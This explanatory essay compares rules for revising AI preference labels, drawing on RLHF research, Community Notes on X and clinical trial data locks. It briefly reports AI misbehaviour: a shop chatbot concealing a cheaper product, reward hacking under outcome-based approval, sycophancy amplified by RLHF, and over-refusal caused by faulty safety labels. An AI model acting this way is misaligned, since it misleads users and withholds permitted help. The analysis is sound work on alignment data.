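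The participants were shopping for imaginary goods, and they gave their second rating after someone told them the relevant fact. In the tax example, annotator 2 judged later than annotator 1 but didn't look up the date, so the last-wins rule restored the wrong answer. The experiment supports replacing a judgment with a better-informed one. Recency is a convenient proxy for being better informed, but it fails whenever the later annotator knows less.

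RLHS also collects each training label once, after the simulated outcome, so it directly shows only the benefit of waiting to collect labels. Extending the result to revising existing labels is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

### Could the model have shaped the outcome?

These results seem to conflict with the argument for MONA, a method in which an overseer approves each step before seeing its consequences. Basing approval on the outcome brought reward hacking back in MONA's loan experiment, but showing evaluators the outcome made the shop chatbot more honest.

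The difference is whether the model in training could have influenced the outcome that someone later judged. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, which is settled before the conversation starts. Liang and colleagues extend this to simulated outcomes. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot can't influence the simulation and gains nothing by trying. The simulation may still contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the agent's own summary influenced the decision.

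This suggests judging a revision by whether the AI being rated helped produce the evidence for it. An annotator who corrects a label after checking the tax authority's website passes this test, but one who raises the rating of a delivery plan because the agent's own dashboard looks excellent does not. Many cases will be harder to classify. Someone who is happier with a chatbot's relationship advice after a month may have been right to follow it, or may have been swayed by talking to the chatbot during that month.

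The paper's failure case shows that fixed facts aren't quite enough. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 model and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that it did have adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain about the outcome, although the purchase scores only 0.81 on true utility.

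The chatbot influenced which dishwasher the customer would learn about, though it could not alter the dishwashers themselves. Partial hindsight covers only the item someone buys, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. If the chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of buying anything, the customer has no new information on which to base a later judgment. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator full information. This would presumably reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but real customers rarely have full information.

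### Preferences that change without new facts

Some people change their answers without having learned anything. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

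If answers change because of slips, keeping the latest one doesn't improve accuracy. For example, if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a slip, the latest is as likely to be wrong as the first, while the majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if people change their answers because they have thought harder, the latest answer is the one to keep, since a majority vote would preserve the view they abandoned.

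Keswani and colleagues found signs of both, but the choices alone weren't enough to tell them apart. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, which might reflect fatigue or a clearer idea of what matters. The researchers conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons. They also found that old answers can become outdated. For the least consistent group, models trained on one session's answers got steadily worse at predicting later answers in three of four tests.

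### Giving recent labels more weight

A developer who expects preferences to drift can gradually discount old labels instead of discarding them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) introduced non-stationary DPO, a version of DPO that does this, in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Ordinary DPO gives each pair a loss of −log σ(h), where h measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the starting model did.

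The new loss for a label recorded at time t, when the present is time T, is

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h)

The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and the formula approaches ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.95 and T = 101, a label from step 100 has a weight of 1, a label from step 51 has a weight of 0.08, and a label from step 1 has a weight of 0.006.

This discount partly solves the problem of frozen labels being hard to outvote. Suppose an old label with weight w prefers A and one new label with weight 1 prefers B. The loss on the pair is smallest when the model's preference for B is 1 / (1 + w). If the old label dates from step 51, that preference is about 93%, compared with 50% without the discount.

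Weighting labels by recency works much less well for quick corrections. If each step is a day, annotator 1's mistaken label is only five days older than the correction, so it still has 77% of the correction's weight. The model would prefer the right answer with a probability of 56%, whereas last-wins would remove the mistake entirely.

Age is also a crude measure of whether a label is out of date. The discount weakens a sound safety label from two years ago as much as a bad one of the same age, even if nobody has disputed the sound one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the underlying problem as a conflict over which values to preserve and which to update, and distinguishes this from forgetting facts.

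In their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues created the drift artificially. In one, they labelled 10,000 training pairs with one reward model up to a certain date and another afterwards, then tested whether a fine-tuned Llama 2 agreed with the second reward model. When the change was recent and most of the labels had flipped, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and the accuracy gap between the methods reached 20%. In another, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method scored above 60%, and the methods that ignored time scored around 55%. When preferences did not change, the new method did as well as ordinary DPO.

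In these tests, the researchers assumed that the newest preferences were right and defined a correct answer as one that matched them. In one group of experiments, they also used the date when preferences changed to choose γ. A developer would know that date if the change came from a new guideline it had issued, but probably not if public opinion had been shifting for a year.

### When the guidelines change

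New guidelines are perhaps the most common reason to want the latest judgment, but replacing old labels with new ones handles them poorly if people have to do the relabelling. Only the pairs that someone judges again will change, so until annotators have worked through the whole dataset, its labels mix two standards and the reward model learns something in between.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made this argument in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They pointed out that safety labels go out of date as guidelines evolve, and that fixing them often means relabelling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. In one of their experiments, some annotators had favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

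The team's alternative was to score answers against written rules during training. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. The total reward is

R = r(y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where r(y) is the ordinary reward model's score for answer y. The φ terms are mostly those probabilities, with a few summary scores for how well the answer fits the rules overall, and the weights w set how much each term counts. If the company decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, it changes the rule and fits the weights again, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. It still has to train the policy again before users notice any difference.

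The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the instructions for the grading model. In their human evaluation, the model trained with rules gave safe answers 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. The model trained on human safety labels was safe 100% of the time but avoided refusing harmless requests only 84.7% of the time. On a score combining the two measures, the model trained with rules got 97.1 and the one trained on human labels got 91.7. A model trained without any safety labels scored 95.8, however, so part of the gap reflects serious faults in the human labels.

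Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators' instructions hadn't specified how often to include a bad refusal among the answers to harmless requests, and only a third of those examples had one. This was enough to cause the refusals, even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. They noticed the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished. They then added a refusal as a bad answer for every harmless request and trained again.

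The rules could also compensate for old labels without anyone editing them. When OpenAI added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the resulting policy became safer and refused 10% fewer harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since launching GPT-4. The method works best where the rules are clear and is much harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is.

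### Regenerating labels from a revised rule

If an AI model produced the original labels, relabelling mostly takes computing time. The developer keeps the prompts and answers, edits the written rule, has the model judge every pair again, and saves the results as a new version in which every label follows the same standard.

A current example is the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train later models. Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document" and expects to correct it. After a revision, Claude could rank the same responses again under the new text, although Anthropic does not say in the document whether it redoes old rankings or only makes new ones.

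The labelling model doesn't need retraining either if it reads the rule each time it makes a judgment. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models from October 2025, to work this way. A developer supplies a written policy along with the text to classify, and can revise the policy whenever the results look wrong. An older kind of classifier, which learns the policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, would need new examples and retraining each time the policy changed.

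Written rules have another advantage when the problem is what people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, to the human preferences in the data, and presents this as a reason to take supervision from explicit rules. If annotators like being agreed with, asking them again later will produce the same labels.

But a rule can contain the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment with automated scoring rules that described supportiveness or courtesy in terms of validating and deferring to the user. Reinforcement learning could amplify that pressure, making the trained model agree with users measurably more. Some individual quirks cancel out when 6,000 annotators label a dataset, but a model applying one badly worded rule can repeat the same mistake across every pair in the new version,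 including pairs that people had labelled correctly before.

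## The case for a correction period that ends on a fixed date

Under last-wins, a label is never final. Someone can replace it an hour before a training run, or two years later when a model that learned from it is already in use. Under the time-locked rule, a label can be corrected for a set period, after which no one can change it.

A fixed correction period keeps much of what is attractive about the other two rules. Annotator 1's switch on day 5 of the tax example counts, because the correction period runs until day 10. If the developer trains only after the labels lock, the model learns from the same labels that will be in the record a year later. Once the date has passed, nobody gains anything by pressuring an annotator, who can no longer change the label. The rule also takes little work to run, since software can enforce a date, whereas a reviewer has to read and consider two answers.

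Much of the useful evidence on how a time lock works in practice comes from social media.

### How X turns ratings into a status

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) began in 2021 and is older than Meta's system, which also has volunteers write and rate notes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that the pilot displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, which left it open to partisan voting. X therefore switched to an algorithm that, like Meta's, selects notes based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

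Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The product f_u · f_n accounts for viewpoint, where f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a single scale. It is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm infers these positions entirely from who rated what, and X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint can explain, and a note needs a high i_n to appear on a post.

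The algorithm chooses the values that minimise

sum of (r − r̂)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (‖f_u‖² + ‖f_n‖²)

where r is the actual rating. The first part is the prediction error, and the rest is a penalty on large values. Because the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint wherever it can.

This simplified example counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, sets μ to 0.5, and ignores leniency and the penalties. Half the raters are at +1 on the scale and half at −1. If everyone at +1 likes a note and everyone at −1 dislikes it, then f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0 predict every rating exactly. A thousand more helpful ratings from the +1 side would leave the note's score, i_n, at 0. If both sides like the note, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5.

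### When the status locks

A new note has the status "needs more ratings", and X won't consider displaying it until it has at least five ratings. Its status can change at any point for two weeks and then locks (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, 2025). X announced the rule in January 2023 and applied it retroactively to notes already more than two weeks old. A contributor's note from February 2024, in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), quotes X's guide: "Statuses are locked after 2 weeks."

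X locks the status, which is the combined result of many ratings, whereas Meta currently also prevents contributors from changing their individual ratings.

A status that can no longer change is useful to anyone whose work depends on it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues downloaded X's data on 1 July 2025. To study how long notes take to succeed, they used only notes written before the end of May, so that none of the statuses would change later. X also uses the final status to score its contributors. A contributor's rating score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't, and newcomers can't write notes until their score reaches 5. If a status could change years later, X would have to keep recalculating who could write notes. A developer who has trained a reward model is in a similar position, but retraining the model costs far more than recalculating scores.

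A deadline doesn't guarantee a verdict, though. In an earlier study by Chuai, Lenzini, Pröllochs and others, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), 83.3% of notes never left "needs more ratings". The lock makes the lack of agreement on those notes permanent.

### Ratings change once a note is visible

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied what happens to the status of notes after X displays them. They did not study model training, so any conclusion about preference labels drawn from their work is an inference.

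The dataset contains 437,396 Community Notes and about 35 million ratings, from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

The researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after each note first appeared. Ratings rose by 39.3% overall after notes appeared, by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and by 17.3% for notes that stayed. Most of the extra ratings were favourable. The number of helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones rose by 0.503 per interval for notes that later disappeared, compared with 0.154 for notes that stayed.

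The mix of raters seems to explain this. Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's history with the note writer's. About 26.5% of the ratings in those eight hours came from people with views similar to the writer's, and 7.9% came from people with opposing views. After a note was displayed, the balance rose by 0.148 per interval among raters with similar views and by 0.139 among those in between. Among raters with opposing views, it fell by 0.032, and by 0.083 for notes that later disappeared.

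A few opposing ratings can matter a lot under X's formula, even though these falls look tiny. In the simplified example, suppose 100 raters at +1 and 10 at −1 all find a note helpful, so i_n is 0.5. Once the note is visible, 10 more people at −1 rate it unhelpful. The −1 side is now evenly split, and the best fit is i_n = 0.25 and f_n = 0.25. The 10 new ratings have halved the note's score, although 92% of its ratings are still helpful.

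Chuai and colleagues tested this by rerunning X's algorithm with some of the ratings removed. Their copy of the algorithm gave 99.8% of notes the same status as X did. Removing the ratings that allies and opponents gave after display substantially raised the scores of disappeared notes and slightly lowered those of surviving notes. Removing only the opponents' ratings raised the scores of disappeared notes the most. They conclude that polarised rating explains much of the disappearance, and that poor note quality is a less likely cause.

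The rerun alone can't establish that. Removing a note's critics will usually improve its score, whether or not the critics were right, and some of the 13,202 notes probably deserved to disappear. Stronger evidence is that opponents became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. Notes on political and health posts were also more likely to disappear than notes on other subjects, while notes on science and the economy were less likely to. But Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and organised manipulation in their data.

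If the same thing happens with preference labels, the timing of a revision matters as well as its content. An annotator who changes a label after trying the new model may be expressing an opinion about the model, rather than comparing two answers as they would before training.

### Two weeks is too late to stop a campaign

X's lock offers little protection against this, because most of the two weeks can fall after the note appears. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after each first had a helpful note, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. The status changed again at least once on 20.6% of the posts. Notes that lost their helpful status did so after a median of 15.5 hours.

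At least some of the pressure is organised. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes Shadow of Ezra, an X account that also runs a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The account posted that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a phone call with Lyndon Johnson. A note refuting this became visible about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked its Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost its status. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

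That timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. Only registered contributors can rate notes, and CJR doesn't report how many of the subscribers were contributors or how they voted. But a lock stops pressure that arrives late, and this campaign started within hours, so if the appeal did work, it succeeded almost two weeks before the lock took effect.

X has tried to address unstable notes by waiting before it displays them. According to its documentation from March 2025, X holds every note that qualifies as helpful for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose that status. X also raised the limit on the share of good notes it would delay this way, from 25% to 60% of those that would have stayed up. Two weeks later, it gave the model information about sudden bursts of ratings. But the waiting period ends when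 the note appears, so it can't catch a campaign that starts in response to the note.

A note on X that disappears after 15 hours has still been shown to many of the post's readers. Slaughter and colleagues report that, for posts whose notes lost helpful status, 65.9% of views came while the note was still up. A training run, by contrast, uses a snapshot of the labels from a single moment, so a label that is wrong then is wrong for the whole run.

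A fixed date also gives an advantage to whoever acts just before it. If annotator 2 had switched the tax label back to A on the evening of day 10, nobody would have had time to respond. A developer can reduce this problem by extending the period for a few days whenever a label changes near the end, though this makes the training date less predictable.

### Do these ratings train AI models?

AI systems now write some of the notes that people rate. CJR identified eight AI accounts that together write 5% to 10% of the notes the public sees each day. In *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and AI models both write notes but only people decide which ones appear. They argue that developers can use the ratings to improve the AI writers, and call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. X hoped to do this, according to *As moderation*,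 an article on the German technology news site heise.

That describes a proposal and a hope, and it isn't clear whether the ratings train any AI writer today. X does use the histories of past notes to train the much simpler model that selects which notes to hold back.

A developer who trained an AI note writer on this feedback would have to choose between fast labels and settled ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data, found that the median note gets a verdict in about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The verdict locks two weeks after the note is created. If the developer used the first verdict, and AI notes lost "helpful" status as often as the notes in Chuai and colleagues' data, about three in ten of the "helpful" labels would later be withdrawn. AI notes may be even less stable, since they attract fewer ratings. *AI Fact-Checking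 in the Wild*, a field test on X, found a median of 22 ratings for AI notes and 51 for human notes.

### Locking before anyone knows the result

Clinical trials lock data in a way that fits preference labels better. In a blinded trial, the people who assess patients don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Staff collect the data, check odd values with the hospitals and correct mistakes. The sponsor, usually a drug company, then locks the database before anyone finds out which patients were in which group. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), sponsors should restrict editing before the final analysis and, in blinded trials, before unblinding.

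The order matters because even accurate corrections can bias a result. Suppose a researcher already knows who took the drug and double-checks a blood pressure reading only when it makes the drug look bad. Even if every correction is right, the errors that make the drug look good stay in the data.

A developer can easily do the same thing with labels held back for testing. If the team rechecks only the pairs where its new model disagreed with the label, each recheck can only raise the model's measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. Wrong labels that agree with the model stay uncorrected. Locking the labels before anyone tests the model prevents this bias, which can arise even if nobody intends to cheat.

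Clinical trial sponsors usually have a written procedure for reopening a locked database when an error could affect the trial's conclusions, for instance if a laboratory reported a batch of results in the wrong units. Someone with authority has to approve the reopening, and staff record what they change and why before locking the database again. A typo that doesn't affect the analysis can normally stay, with an explanation on file.

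### How long the correction period should last

A longer period catches more errors but delays training. Suppose half of the remaining errors come to light every 14 days. The share found after t days is then

1 − 2^(−t / 14)

Lambert's typical contract illustrates the drawback. A vendor delivers about six weekly batches, and the buyer wants visible progress by the fourth or fifth. Suppose each batch contains 1,000 wrong labels and has its own correction period. If the first batch arrives on day 7, the fifth arrives on day 35.

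| Correction period | Errors corrected per batch | Errors left per batch | Batches locked by day 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 500 (50%) | 500 | 3 |
| 28 days | 750 (75%) | 250 | 1 |
| 56 days | about 938 (94%) | about 62 | 0 |

With a 56-day correction period, the first batch doesn't lock until day 63, three weeks after the vendor has delivered everything. The buyer would have to pay for all six batches before it could judge their quality from a locked one. If the buyer trains on labels before they lock, the model may not match the final record.

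The developer could instead choose one lock date for every batch, such as day 49. That is simpler, but the first batch would get 42 days of scrutiny and the last only 7. On the same assumption, annotators would find 88% of the errors in the first batch and 29% in the last.

A developer who can put a price on delay can calculate the best length. If leaving one wrong label in a batch costs 1 unit and each day of waiting costs c units, the total cost is

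1,000 · 2^(−t / 14) + c · t

A developer who waits catches about 50 errors a day at first, and this rate halves every two weeks. The developer should stop waiting when the rate falls to c, the number of wrong labels that would be as bad as a day's delay. If c is 25, the best period is about 14 days. If c is 5, it is about 46 days, and if c is more than 50, the developer should not wait at all. Delay does much less harm to a team that can train on older, locked labels in the meantime.

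The constant 14-day half-life is probably optimistic for long periods, because people find the obvious errors first. Suppose half the errors are misclicks with a half-life of 7 days, and the other half are subtle factual mistakes with a half-life of 140 days. A 14-day period then catches 41% of all errors, a 28-day period 53%, and a 56-day period 62%. Extending the period from 28 to 56 days therefore adds 9 percentage points, compared with 19 under the constant half-life. Errors are also found only if someone looks for them, so a longer period doesn't help a developer who never checks the labels.

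### Errors that surface after the lock

The errors that go unnoticed longest may be the most serious. Annotators notice a misclick within minutes, but a team might take months to discover that a software bug reversed an afternoon's labels, or that several winning answers recommended a dangerous combination of medicines. A strict lock makes no distinction between these errors and a trivial slip.

X can tolerate locking in errors better than an AI developer can, because posts get most of their views early. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate by Renault and colleagues (2024) that a note takes 15 hours to appear on average, by which time the post has usually reached 80% of its audience. Locking a wrong note status after two weeks therefore affects few readers. But preference labels can stay in use for years. Researchers were still training models on HH-RLHF in 2026, four years after its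 release.

A developer will want an exception to the deadline for emergencies, and someone has to decide what counts as one. If the annotator who wants the change decides, any late change can become an emergency, and the deadline does little to prevent revisions. The team that trained the model is also a poor choice, because it has already seen the results and may look hardest for errors in the labels that made its model look bad.

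A numerical threshold would not avoid the problem. If the developer reopened the record automatically whenever a fault affected more than 1,000 labels, for example, someone would still have to establish that the fault existed and which labels it affected. The number of labels is also a poor guide to the damage. In Mu and colleagues' first attempt, faults in a small amount of safety data made the model refuse every harmless request.

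The decision therefore needs a reviewer who didn't propose the change and doesn't benefit from it. For late corrections, the time-locked rule then becomes the adjudicated one. The correction period still saves the reviewer a lot of work, since in the first calculation a 28-day period leaves at most 250 errors per batch to be reported late, instead of 1,000. The exception would also help in the tax example if annotator 1 looked up the deadline on day 11 and the reviewer ruled before training began on day 12.

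## The case for changing labels only after independent review

Adjudication requires independent review for every change to a label, not just for late corrections as a time-locked record does. Anyone who wants to change a label has to give a reason, and somebody else decides whether it is good enough. Under the other three rules, only the timing of a judgment matters.

In the tax example, annotator 1 could write on day 5 that Answer A has the wrong deadline and link to the tax authority's page. A reviewer could confirm the error in a minute. Annotator 2, who prefers A on day 20 without looking up the date, has no evidence that A's deadline is right.

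A reviewer who knows the stated reason for a change also knows what evidence to ask for. If an annotator reports a misclick, their word is usually enough. If the reason is a new guideline, the reviewer needs its text. A sincere change of opinion is harder to review, because there may be no evidence that either view was a mistake.

### From two opinions to a final label

In a typical procedure, two annotators label the same pair of answers without seeing each other's choice, and each writes a reason. The developer measures how often they agree, since low agreement can mean the instructions are unclear. When they disagree, a third person reads the answers and both reasons and chooses the final label.

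It matters who writes the reasons for a label, and when. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that the explanations in e-SNLI, a well-known dataset, were written later by people who had not chosen the labels. A reviewer who relied on them would be judging someone else's guess at the annotator's reasoning.

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa. The plain percentage is misleading, because two people who chose at random would still agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

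κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 73, about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the pairs, or 50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means the annotators achieved 46% of the possible improvement over chance.

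The same 73 agreements would be much less impressive if both annotators picked the first answer 80% of the time. Chance would then produce 68 agreements, and kappa would be only 0.16.

We can estimate how much the third person adds by assuming for now that every pair has a right answer, and that the two annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Agreement of 73% then means each is right about 84% of the time. In 100 pairs, they disagree on 27 and are both wrong on about 3.

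One annotator alone would get 16 pairs wrong. A reviewer who settled all 27 disagreements correctly would leave only the 3 errors that both annotators made. But a reviewer no more accurate than the annotators would leave about 7 errors, the same as a majority vote of three people. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the reviewer knowing more than the annotators did, for instance by reading both annotators' reasons and checking the facts.

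Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that annotators share. If neither annotator looks up the tax deadline, both may prefer the concise answer even if it gives the wrong date, and no reviewer will check their labels.

### What happened when annotators reviewed each other

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested a form of review designed to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and, instead of labelling preferences, decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left the question open. They could give more than one answer, with a one-sentence explanation for each.

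At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, and rejected 11% of their own. In 188 of the 500 items, at least one label no longer had the support of anyone who had originally given it, and the team counted those labels as errors.

In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the text left this open, since it gave only the lowest price. Another said the text ruled it out, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On review, that annotator withdrew the answer, although two of the other three thought the explanation for it made sense.

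This case is awkward for anyone designing a revision rule because the person who made the judgment no longer believed it, but most independent reviewers would have kept it. A reviewer ruling on a withdrawal should probably give that person's reason more weight than a stranger's approval of the original judgment.

### Hiding the consequences from the reviewer

Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid the names to reduce group dynamics. When the labels will train or test a model, there is also a good case for hiding from reviewers how a ruling would affect that model's results, much as blinded clinical trials hide which patients got the drug.

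Suppose a reviewer rules on 100 close calls in a test set of 1,000 pairs, and the developer's new model disagrees with the current label on all of them. Judging the answers alone, the reviewer would change 50 labels. If the reviewer knows the model's score is at stake and gives it the benefit of the doubt in ten more cases, its measured accuracy rises by another percentage point, though each of those ten rulings would look reasonable on its own.

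Blinding doesn't help if the developer submits only labels that count against its model, as in the earlier example of selective rechecking. Adding randomly chosen, unchallenged pairs to the reviewer's queue would help, since some of those will be mislabelled in the model's favour.

The order of the answers matters too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from NVIDIA, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answers may have been better on average, but showing reviewers the answers in random order would help separate differences in quality from the effect of position.

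### HelpSteer2-Preference removes disagreements

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) came before *HelpSteer3-Preference* and collected its scores in much the same way, with justifications typically about four sentences long. It describes most of the adjudication procedure, but without the third reviewer.

The instructions ranked correctness above formatting and clarity and told annotators to search the internet when unsure whether an answer was correct. Under those instructions, both annotators in the tax example should have looked up the date before choosing.

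The team filtered out disagreements instead of sending them to a reviewer. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, it kept the three closest scores for each pair and excluded from training the pairs that averaged about zero, which made up 22% of the samples here. It also dropped the 10% of tasks where the three closest scores spanned more than two points. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The two filters left 7,118 pairs.

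| Scores included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All scores | 0.489 |
| Three closest scores, without widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs that average about zero | 0.878 |

(Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more heavily. Here, a gap three times as wide counts nine times as much.)

Most of that improvement comes from the method itself, because removing annotators who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. The effect on reward models is better evidence. A model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when the team put the widely split pairs back, and to 92.3% when it also used every annotator's score instead of the closest three.

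Those gains are modest. RewardBench treats one choice in each pair as correct, so it can't show whether the reward model became worse at recognising questions on which people reasonably disagree.

The written reasons were less useful for training than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained some models to both write a justification and choose an answer. The best of these scored 88.1%, while a similar model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0%. The dataset was small, so a larger one might give a different result. A human reviewer can still use a justification to see what the annotator noticed or missed.

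### Skywork-Reward-V2 reverses labels on a large scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a process closer to adjudicated revision, though most of the decisions are automated. (Rufus-Air took all its rewards from a model in this series.) The team at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to identify which labels to trust.

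People checked a small part of the data and gave it what the paper calls "gold" labels. For fact-checking tasks, they had to use a search engine. They could consult AI models but could not leave the whole decision to them. A group of language models then read similar examples that people had already judged and gave other pairs "silver" labels. The team repeated this process eight times, each time looking for new pairs similar to those its reward model got wrong.

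The team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs with two reward models, one trained only on gold labels. A pair kept its original label if the gold model and either the other reward model or the language-model judges agreed with it. The final training set had 26 million pairs. Fewer than 500,000 had gone through full human verification.

The team also tested what made the human checks useful. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Checks by reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving the reviewers notes on what a good answer required raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and AI tools, raised it to 3.2. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer who knew no more than the annotators added little beyond an extra vote.

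The most relevant test for revision concerned pairs that had failed the checks. Should a developer throw them away or reverse their labels and keep them? Liu and colleagues compared the two on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. These are the average reward-model scores after eight rounds:

| Treatment of pairs that failed the checks | With human-guided checks | With automatic checks only |
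|---|---|---|
| Removed | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Kept with the label reversed | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Without any checks, the score was 72.2. Reversing labels added four points when human judgments guided the decision and almost nothing when they didn't. This is fairly strong evidence for one part of adjudication, the requirement that a trustworthy judge evaluate a proposed change.

However, nobody reviewed each reversal individually. People agreed with 92% of the reversals in a random sample from the large-scale filter. If that rate held for a million reversed labels, about 80,000 would be wrong. The team acknowledges that it lacked the budget to examine the reversed pairs thoroughly and that some may contain noisy or unrepresentative preferences.

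### What review costs

Each human-checked pair in the Skywork project took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost roughly $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people made about 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months.

Suppose two people label each of 100,000 pairs and disagree on 27% of them. At Skywork's prices, reviewing all 27,000 disagreements once would cost between $2,700 and $18,900. That is small compared with the cost of training a large model, although having a second person label every pair doubles the original annotation cost.

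Time is the bigger problem, because at Skywork's pace the reviews would take 9 to 14 weeks, longer than the six-week delivery schedule in the typical contract Lambert describes. A larger team could work faster.

Using several reviewers takes much more time. In the VariErr project, each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items, and about 15 hours reviewing. The four reviews together took about 60 hours, or about seven minutes per item. A developer could review a test set or a disputed safety category this way, but probably not every label.

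Reviewers can save time by checking only the labels that software flags as suspicious, but this works only if the software flags the ones that need review.

### When neither annotator is wrong

The calculation about the third reviewer depends on every pair having a right answer. Many pairs have none, and this is the most serious objection to adjudication.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual judgments behind two preference datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. Annotators had conflicting preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long, and the other takes 53 words to say that it depends on the person's taste. A reviewer can't discover which length is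 correct, so a ruling on the pair would only add another opinion and let it overrule the first two.

The researchers sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Answer length contributed to 38% of those they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Other disagreements arose because the prompt had more than one reasonable interpretation, or because annotators differed on when and how a chatbot should refuse a request.

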